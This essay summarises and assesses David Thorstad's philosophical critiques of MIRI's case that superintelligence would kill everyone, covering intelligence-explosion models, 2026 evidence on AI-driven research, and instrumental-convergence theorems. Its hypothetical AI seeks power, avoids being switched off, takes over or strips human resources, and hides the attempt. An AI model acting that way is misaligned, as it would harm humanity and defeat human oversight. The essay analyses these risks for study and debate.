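# David Thorstad's critique of Yudkowsky's and MIRI's arguments for AI catastrophe

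## MIRI's argument and its philosophical critic

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans, everyone will die. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks people who make such predictions have not supported their premises well enough to justify their confidence. He does not claim to have shown that advanced AI would be safe.

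Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. For most of its history MIRI did technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. An AI is misaligned if it has other goals or behaves in ways that are bad for humans. MIRI now argues that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) and that the world should stop trying to build one.

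The danger is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the money and many of the staff for work on existential risk from AI come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Thorstad writes largely with that movement in mind. Its members' beliefs about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe influence where a good deal of money goes, so the quality of the arguments has practical consequences.

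### The argument of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the fullest popular statement of MIRI's case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument, which they present informally, has five premises.

1. Superintelligence is possible, and AI companies are on course to build it. According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares give several grounds for this. Some executives openly plan to build superintelligence and would profit from success. Companies could also hand AI research over to AI systems, which might then carry the field forward quickly. And no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones: airplanes and nuclear weapons once looked unattainable too, and physics allowed them.

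2. Developers grow such a system, and they do not get to choose its goals. Training consists of adjusting billions of numbers inside the system, a little at a time, until its outputs score well on whatever the developers measure. The developers understand this procedure, but they cannot read from the finished numbers what the system will try to bring about. Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food and ended up with a species that invents sweeteners without calories. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that superintelligences "can end up with an enormously wide variety of terminal goals", meaning things an AI wants for their own sake.

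3. Almost none of those goals would leave a place for humans. Whatever an AI ultimately wants, it will probably do better with more energy, more raw material and nobody able to switch it off. This is the idea of instrumental convergence: some means, such as power or survival, serve so many goals that most intelligent agents will pursue them. Drivers are bound for many places, in the authors' comparison, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. A superintelligence with strange goals would therefore be dangerous without any wish to hurt anyone. It would be indifferent to humans and would put the resources they live on to some other use. Nor would it have much reason to keep them as workers or trading partners, since it could make things that served its purposes better.

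4. Humanity would lose the conflict. The publisher's description of the book likens it to chess, where programs now beat the best human players without a close game. A spectator at such a match cannot foresee the program's moves but can foresee who will win. Yudkowsky and Soares claim the same kind of knowledge about superintelligence.

5. Humanity would get no second try. Engineers usually get a new technology right after a series of failures. An alignment technique for superintelligence has to work on the first system that is able to kill everyone, and developers can have tested it only on systems that were not. A weaker AI with no prospect of taking over may behave well for reasons that stop applying once the prospect is real.

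The book's title is a conditional, so its argument can hold even if it is quite uncertain what AI companies will achieve and when. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away can still agree that building it with today's methods would be fatal. The argument depends mostly on the step from goals that nobody chose to a conflict that humans lose. Goals that developers cannot predict are not necessarily dangerous, since they might be varied and mostly harmless. To show that such goals are dangerous, Yudkowsky and Soares need a form of instrumental convergence strong enough that the AI goes on to take everything.

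The speed of AI progress also matters, though less obviously. If AI systems improved slowly, developers would have longer to learn from near misses, and the claim that there is no second try would seem weaker. It would still have some force, because even slow progress would include a first system that could defeat humanity.

### How confident Yudkowsky and Soares are

The book's thesis is that everyone dies if some company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", the main condition as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped in *If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*. In his 2025 review of the book, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds a second condition that he takes the authors to intend, "under anything like present conditions". He agrees with nearly all of the thesis but would put "probably" before "dies".

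Under these conditions, the claim would not cover a superintelligence built much later, by a different method and with a mature science of alignment. AI Frontiers (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, reports that the authors see loss of control as the default outcome if developers go ahead without solving a problem they do not currently know how to solve.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less sure about dates and the course of events than about the outcome, human extinction. The middle part of the book is a story in which one AI escapes control and humanity dies out. In *Resources for Part II*, another page of the online supplement, they say that the story "isn't a prediction" and warn readers against fixating on a single narrative. MIRI also makes the case in *The Problem* (2025), an essay that it wrote independently of the book. It starts from the AI companies' stated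 aim of building AI that can do anything a human can do, and says that recent progress seems to have brought that aim within reach.

Other people who worry about AI are far less certain. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a widely read report on power-seeking AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. Thorstad doubts that the risk is even that high, so he could not accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument even if they lowered their confidence to Carlsmith's level.

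### Thorstad's work and the demand he makes

Thorstad received his doctorate from Harvard in May 2020 and, according to his CV, became a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that July. The institute, which existed from 2018 to 2025, brought philosophers, economists and psychologists together to work on what its *History of GPI* describes as unresolved questions for people who want to do the most good. In August 2023 he became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt. His field, according to Vanderbilt's page on him, is epistemology and value theory. He works particularly on bounded rationality (what rationality requires of agents with limited time and information) and how it bears on altruistic decisions.

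Thorstad has written the blog *Reflective Altruism* since 2022. In *Blog update* (Thorstad 2024), he says its purpose is to use academic research "to drive positive change within and around the effective altruism ...". The same post describes his research on longtermism, the view that in a large class of decisions the best thing to do is whatever is best for the long-term future. His main aim is to show that a person can like science, mathematics and decision theory, judge acts mainly by their consequences, and still reasonably be unconvinced by longtermism. He is an unusual critic because he shares many philosophical views with the people he criticises, and because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on existential risk, funded one of his papers on AI.

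Thorstad argues that a strong claim needs a correspondingly strong argument. He states this most directly in a series of posts on "epistemics", the effective altruists' word for the practices that shape what a community believes. In the sixth post of the *Epistemics* series, Thorstad (2023) discusses Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He writes that it is not enough to show that such a claim is physically possible, that current evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few suggestive considerations favour it. His examples include very high present levels of existential risk and ambitious expectations about growth in artificial intelligence.

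He reasons that an extraordinary claim is unlikely at the outset, so ordinary evidence leaves it unlikely. To take a made-up example, suppose a claim begins with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is odds of 1 to 999, and someone finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten, giving 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1%. For the claim to become as likely as not, the evidence would have to be 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

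Much then depends on how plausible a claim is before the evidence is considered. A defender of MIRI can answer that it is not improbable at the outset that a machine far more capable than humans, and indifferent to them, would be deadly, and that the burden of proof falls on anyone who expects such a machine to be harmless. Sagan's maxim cannot settle this dispute, because it tells people how much evidence they need only once they agree on how surprising the claim is, and they do not agree about AI.

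Thorstad's academic papers are less exposed to this answer because they seldom rely on the maxim alone. He usually works out which claim an argument for catastrophe needs, then asks whether the available arguments support that claim or only a weaker one that resembles it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) takes this approach and concludes that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish it in a strong enough form. An objection like this removes support for a conclusion, but someone could accept it in full and still think the conclusion is true, or too likely to ignore.

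### Which texts answer Yudkowsky or MIRI

Thorstad's earliest paper on AI, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenges the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom on the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines mathematical results offered as evidence that many artificial agents would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best known of these in 2021. The 2026 paper returns to theorems of this kind and also examines an informal argument from misalignment.

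Thorstad names Yudkowsky in his blog posts. He questioned Yudkowsky's standing as an authority in the first *Epistemics* post (2023) and criticised him at more length in the sixth. The tenth, *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), has other targets. Thorstad also began a series of posts responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

| Text | Date | Target | Link to Yudkowsky or MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
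| *Against the singularity hypothesis* | Working paper 2022; *Philosophical Studies* 2024 | Chalmers and Bostrom on self-improving AI | Indirect |
| *Exaggerating the risks*, Parts 6–8 (blog) | 2023 | Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI | Indirect |
| *Epistemics*, Part 1 (blog) | April 2023 | Funding, publication and deference in effective altruism | Direct, in a short passage on Yudkowsky |
| *Epistemics*, Part 6 (blog) | October 2023 | Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky on extraordinary claims | Direct, though its example is not AI |
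| *What power-seeking theorems do not show* | 2024 | Power-seeking theorems, above all Turner's | Mostly indirect |
| *Epistemics*, Part 10 (blog) | December 2025 | Writers who give disputed claims a nontrivial probability without new argument | Indirect |
| Series on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (blog) | After September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Direct |
| *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* | June 2026 | The argument from misalignment; Turner's theorems | Indirect |

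In his papers on the value of reducing existential risk, Thorstad makes a separate argument about how much good lowering the risk would do, not about how large the risk from AI is.

Thorstad therefore addresses Yudkowsky most directly in his least formal texts. He calls his blog "largely unvetted" and considers much of his academic work significantly better. His paper's material on an early power-seeking theorem from MIRI is a partial exception, but in his 2024 update he planned to discuss the theorem on the blog because he expected journal referees to cut that material. Otherwise, his papers bear on MIRI only where Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same step as the people he answers. They clearly rely on instrumental convergence, which they defend under that name. They depend less on the singularity hypothesis, since their book treats AI that speeds up AI research as one reason to expect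 superintelligence, and they could drop that reason and keep the rest of their argument.

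## Would self-improving AI grow rapidly more intelligent?

### The case for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The new machine could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably follow.

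Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI, turned this into a question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get faster hardware or better algorithms, and the question is how much more thinking it gets in return. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out, and if it is above one, the reaction grows exponentially. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not come out late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance when the reaction would sustain itself. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands intelligence well enough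 to do the same for AI.

He sketches three outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work and self-improvement soon stalls. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single system matters much. In an "explosion", the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself outpaces everyone else.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion partly by appealing to human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence do not seem to become exponentially harder. He adds that humans invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing more hardware, without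 waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He still calls the size of the returns from self-improvement an open problem, and he asks each side to state its assumptions formally enough that historical evidence could refute them.

### What Thorstad denies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) defines the hypothesis by three components. First, the general intelligence of artificial agents grows through recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one. Second, this growth accelerates. Third, it continues until it produces a discontinuity in human history, with humanity's fate in the hands of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. David Chalmers, for example, considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

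The strength of this claim depends on what "accelerates" means. Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at regular intervals, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. Thorstad notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Most defenders have faster growth in mind, usually hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

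Such growth does happen for a while. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion. Thorstad therefore asks for a reason to think that growth in intelligence would continue over many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would grow rapidly more intelligent.

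1. The claim is extraordinary, so its defenders carry the burden of proof.

2. Good ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, and they made up for it with vastly more money and staff. Thorstad does not expect AI researchers to escape this, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them.

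3. One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the last tenth cannot shrink at all, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. Factories, mines and power plants also take time to build.

4. Physical limits get in the way. Transistors are now only about ten times the diameter of an atom, crowded circuits overheat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

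5. Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the inputs that produce it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

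Thorstad then asks whether Chalmers or Bostrom has met the burden. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was not so different from an average human, designed a computer, while the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of the field, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not invent the computer.

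In a more detailed argument, Bostrom sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Growth is exponential if effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by letting recalcitrance fall as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, as the chip figures show, and that capacity is not intelligence. Bostrom also suggests copying a human brain into software, feeding an AI the Library of Congress and finding one brilliant programming insight. Thorstad thinks some of these are plausible ways for AI to improve, but he sees no evidence that the improvement would last, and he thinks the appeal to a single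 insight only restates the hope that Bostrom was supposed to justify.

In the 2022 working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he more cautiously calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend and leaves more room for new evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, that the stock of computer chips is fixed, and that a system twice as capable does research twice as fast. Suppose also that capability doubles r times whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Total research must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double capability, so each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Because the systems now work twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. The numbers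 below assume that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 times | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 24.6 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 74% more research than the last but still arrives sooner, because the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an intelligence explosion only if they are steep enough to bring r below one.

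The value of r could not stay at 1.25 forever, because the doubling times would add up to only 7.7 years, at which point capability would be infinite. Both sides must accept that r eventually falls, but they disagree about how capable AI becomes before then. If r were 1.25 for three doublings and then dropped to 0.8, capability would grow eightfold in about 2.6 years and then slow down. During those 2.6 years, nobody could tell from the growth curve alone that the slowdown was coming. In these terms, Thorstad's complaint is that Chalmers and Bostrom give no good reason to expect r to stay above one for long enough.

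Experiments on scarce chips could also be a bottleneck in this example. If research needs them, doubling the researchers' capability will less than double the speed of research, and growth may slow even with r above one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a similar model and warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if progress depends on experiments as well as thinking.

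### Which objections reach Yudkowsky

Thorstad attributes the best-known argument for existential risk from AI to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, citing the 2013 report, and treats the singularity hypothesis as the argument's first premise. But he does not examine the report's reasoning, so readers have to work out which of his objections apply to it.

Of Thorstad's objections, the one to Chalmers applies most clearly to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky quotes the proportionality thesis as the key issue, and his evidence from human evolution has the weakness that Thorstad finds in the Turing example. It consists of a few past steps, all at or below the human level, which provide little evidence about returns far above that level. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof also applies, although Yudkowsky concedes much of it by calling the problem open. The objection to Bostrom's history of computing is harder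 to apply, because Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument does not use that history.

Yudkowsky anticipated the points about hard-to-find ideas and slowly growing intelligence, which are almost exactly his case for a fizzle. He answers that the record of human research is a poor guide to researchers who improve themselves, because human researchers' brains never improved. Thorstad's reply to this kind of answer is that the difficulty lies in the problems. The example shows that each is right about one part of the calculation. The problems determine how much research the next doubling needs, and the researchers determine how quickly it gets done. We can't determine which effect is larger for AI from evidence about drug approvals or hominids.

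Yudkowsky points out that a rational agent, unlike a heap of uranium, looks for ways around bottlenecks. This is a fair reason to distrust any argument that relies on one specific bottleneck, but it does not show that a way around always exists or is quick.

### The replies

In *Summary*, Harris (2024) condensed Thorstad's paper for the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruists. In the comments, Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI objected that standard models of economic growth, which assume strong diminishing returns to innovation, still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace most human work and the economy can keep producing more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He had listed them among five reasons for doubt and then asked for an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons.

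He also said that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that Sevilla should take economic claims to economics journals. Matthew Barnett saw no real distinction, because economists generally regard technology as the main cause of long-run growth. Harris partly agreed with Thorstad: an AI that can do most people's jobs might transform the economy without being able to overpower humanity. I think Thorstad's side has the stronger argument under his definition, but Sevilla's models are a valid reply to anyone who treats diminishing returns as a refutation.

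Another commenter, RobertM, asked what evidence short of an intelligence explosion would persuade Thorstad. The comments contain no answer. Meanwhile, economists have also studied self-improving AI. According to a July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of its researchers and seven other economists wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which uses simple models to study how AI may speed up AI research.

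The fullest philosophical reply is *Rebooting the singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and is less affected by the objections. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring dangerous changes in a short time. This view concedes much to Thorstad, who mainly argues against growth over many orders of magnitude. It also makes his conclusion less reassuring, since three or four rapid doublings might be enough to cause serious trouble.

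In the empirical half, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson build a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate and look for evidence about returns to software research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already concluded from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The estimates are rough. For one that *Rebooting the singularity* relies on, the corrected 90% interval for r is 0.82 to 2.42, which is consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

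The model also assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Critics object that a thousand copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots. The defence is that a company hiring a thousand more engineers has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, which it could avoid by copying its best engineer. That makes copies more useful than the critics suggest, though it does not show that the thousandth copy adds as much as the second.

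It is also unclear how far research labour can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, the two were substitutes. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they had to increase together, so a shortage of chips would hold research back.

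### Evidence from 2026

Thorstad published before AI did much AI research. It now does a considerable amount, and three measurements from late 2026 bear on his objections.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Thorstad had invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. Time horizons are such a measure, which damages his fifth reason.

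Still, a constant doubling time is exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate stays constant rather than accelerating. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers a computer can check. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The trend also does not measure how much of the improvement came from AI doing AI research, as opposed to more chips and human ideas.

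Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. For example, a 20-hour task need not take twice the intelligence of a 10-hour task. This problem also weakens Thorstad's own evidence from chess ratings. The ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds.

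Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it for particular uses. From figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. Of the three results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that ideas get harder to find, because the pace actually changed. But it covers less than a year at one company, and the test text was OpenAI's own code. One or two large discoveries could produce such a drop without making the next discovery any easier, and the loss curve does not show whether humans or AI made them.

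Anthropic's measurement concerns who does the work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. A share of the work is an input, and it says nothing directly about how much faster research goes. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest went on as before, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35. (AI also helps with work that humans lead, so the true effect could be larger.)

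METR has tried to measure the speed-up at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the difference, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

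The pace can also change for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities at about the time that companies introduced models that reason step by step and began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). One of its four measures showed no acceleration.

Davidson, who has defended the singularity hypothesis in print, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that shortages could still slow progress a little later. This seems right. The 2026 evidence makes Thorstad's doubts about rapid near-term progress look considerably weaker than they did in 2024. It has much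 less bearing on his doubt that acceleration would last, because a year or two of data again covers only one stretch of the curve. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which cites Thorstad on this point, growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shape well before any singularity.

### Does the 2025 book need rapid self-improvement?

Clara Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on fast takeoff, a rapid and sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman AI. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of their book in the magazine *Asterisk*, she complains that they give fast takeoff two sentences in their introduction and never defend it. Yet she finds that they rely on it in their story of an AI takeover and in their claim that humanity gets only one try. She argues that if AI improves continuously, researchers can learn from systems that closely resemble the dangerous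 ones and will have more than one try. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but Collier was not persuaded.

One reader, replying to Collier, distinguishes two problems. The first is that developers cannot precisely choose the goals of an AI they create by training. The second is that even an AI with acceptable goals might come to interpret them differently as it learns to think better, much as people revise their views on reflection. Neither problem requires an intelligence explosion, since either could arise in a system that humans had improved slowly over decades.

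The reply successfully defends the claim that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals. It gives less support to the claim that nobody would notice and correct those goals in time, which is where Collier's objection is strongest. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a weak system's good behaviour proves little about a strong one, but that answer must also hold when the two systems are almost alike.

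Thorstad raises related difficulties for arguments for catastrophe that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis. If AI systems grow more intelligent at a slower pace, rival systems and human institutions have time to respond, so it is harder to see how one AI would come to dominate the world. Less powerful systems might be unable to destroy humanity even if they tried. He adds that distant threats make a weaker case for acting now, although this does little to weaken the book's thesis, which is conditional.

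The book's argument can do without recursive self-improvement as a route to superintelligence, but its near-certainty that everyone dies is harder to justify without some kind of abrupt change. Without one, much more depends on whether AI systems would try to take power in the first place, and whether they would hide the attempt from people watching for it.

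## Would advanced AI seek power over humanity?

Thorstad takes his statement of the power-seeking argument from Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals (Possibility).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (Incentives).
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (Alignment Difficulty).
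4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways (Power-Seeking).
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power (Disempowerment).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (Catastrophe).

Thorstad's papers concentrate on instrumental convergence, which supports the third and fourth premises. Bostrom's standard statement of the idea infers one claim from another. Thorstad separates the two and adds a stronger one:

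- **Goal Realization:** certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would in fact pursue those means.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he works for a salary to get it. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Few people go as far as robbing banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that advanced AI would seek power over humanity, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the weaker claim that power would help AI achieve its goals.

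Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this about people. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other values, and they doubt training would reliably give an AI such values. The example shows that knowing power is useful to an agent is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

### MIRI's theorem

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to make instrumental convergence precise. Thorstad calls their model the Regional Allocation Model.

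The universe consists of n regions. At each step, region i is in some state sᵢ and the agent chooses an action for it, and the two together determine the region's next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the state of each region and adds the values up:

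U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

It then chooses the plan whose final state has the highest total. (Thorstad's version adds up utility over every step, but his objections don't depend on this.) An agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than went into making it.

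Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems. First, if an agent is indifferent to a region and can take a cheap lunch there without disturbing its best plan elsewhere, then some optimal plan extracts resources from the region. Second, if those resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts some. Third, the second result also holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

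Their "Bit Universe" shows how this works. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible at the end, with the count in each region multiplied by a weight.

Suppose an agent can act on two regions of four bits each. Region A starts as 0000 and has weight 1. Humans live in region H, which starts as 1100 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to what happens there. The agent starts with no energy, so it must burn bits to flip others. If it uses only A, it can burn two bits to flip the other two and end with 11XX, where X marks a burned bit. This outcome is worth 2. If it burns all four bits in H, it can flip every bit in A and end with 1111, which is worth 4. The agent's best plan therefore destroys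 everything in the humans' region.

Now let the agent care about H, with weight w.

| Weight on H | Final state of H | Final state of A | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 11XX | 111X | 3 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 1111 | 1XXX | 1 + 4w |

The agent changes H at every weight w. When w is above 1, it even burns bits in A for energy to turn H's 0s into 1s, which helps the people in H only if they wanted more 1s.

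Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against people who expect a superintelligence to leave humans alone or trade with them. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, thinks resources are so abundant that a powerful AI would have no reason to compete for ours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent could take the Earth's resources as well as those in space. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible because each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent would trade with humans only while trade gained it more resources than force would.

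### How much the theorem proves

The conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that the agent is indifferent. Thorstad compares this indifference to his own attitude toward coffee beans, which he grinds every morning because he cares little for their welfare. The first two theorems assume an agent that does not care about a region and can benefit from it, which leaves little to prove. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the idea obvious.

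The model is still a good answer to Tipler, who thinks that even an indifferent AI would leave people alone. But it doesn't answer Thorstad's question of why an AI would be indifferent in the first place, because it takes the agent's values as given. It also barely covers human resistance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that it can include other agents only if the main agent can predict how its actions will turn out around them. If humans could force an AI to use up enough resources in taking theirs, the AI would gain little from it.

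The third theorem doesn't require indifference, so it looks more threatening. Thorstad objects that it addresses which trade-offs an AI would accept rather than which goals it would pursue. A superintelligence that sometimes moved resources out of the humans' region would not be alarming, since governments routinely move resources between regions. A catastrophe would require it to accept trade-offs large enough to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorem shows only that it would take some resources.

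Moral philosophers have long debated such trade-offs and proposed many ways to block the worst ones. An agent could follow rules against certain acts whatever the benefit, give priority to whoever is worst off, or put a ceiling on how valuable any outcome can be. Thorstad asks why a superintelligence could not do the same. He calls this the "wise fool" problem, in which the AI is clever enough to defeat humanity but has preferences as simple as counting 1s.

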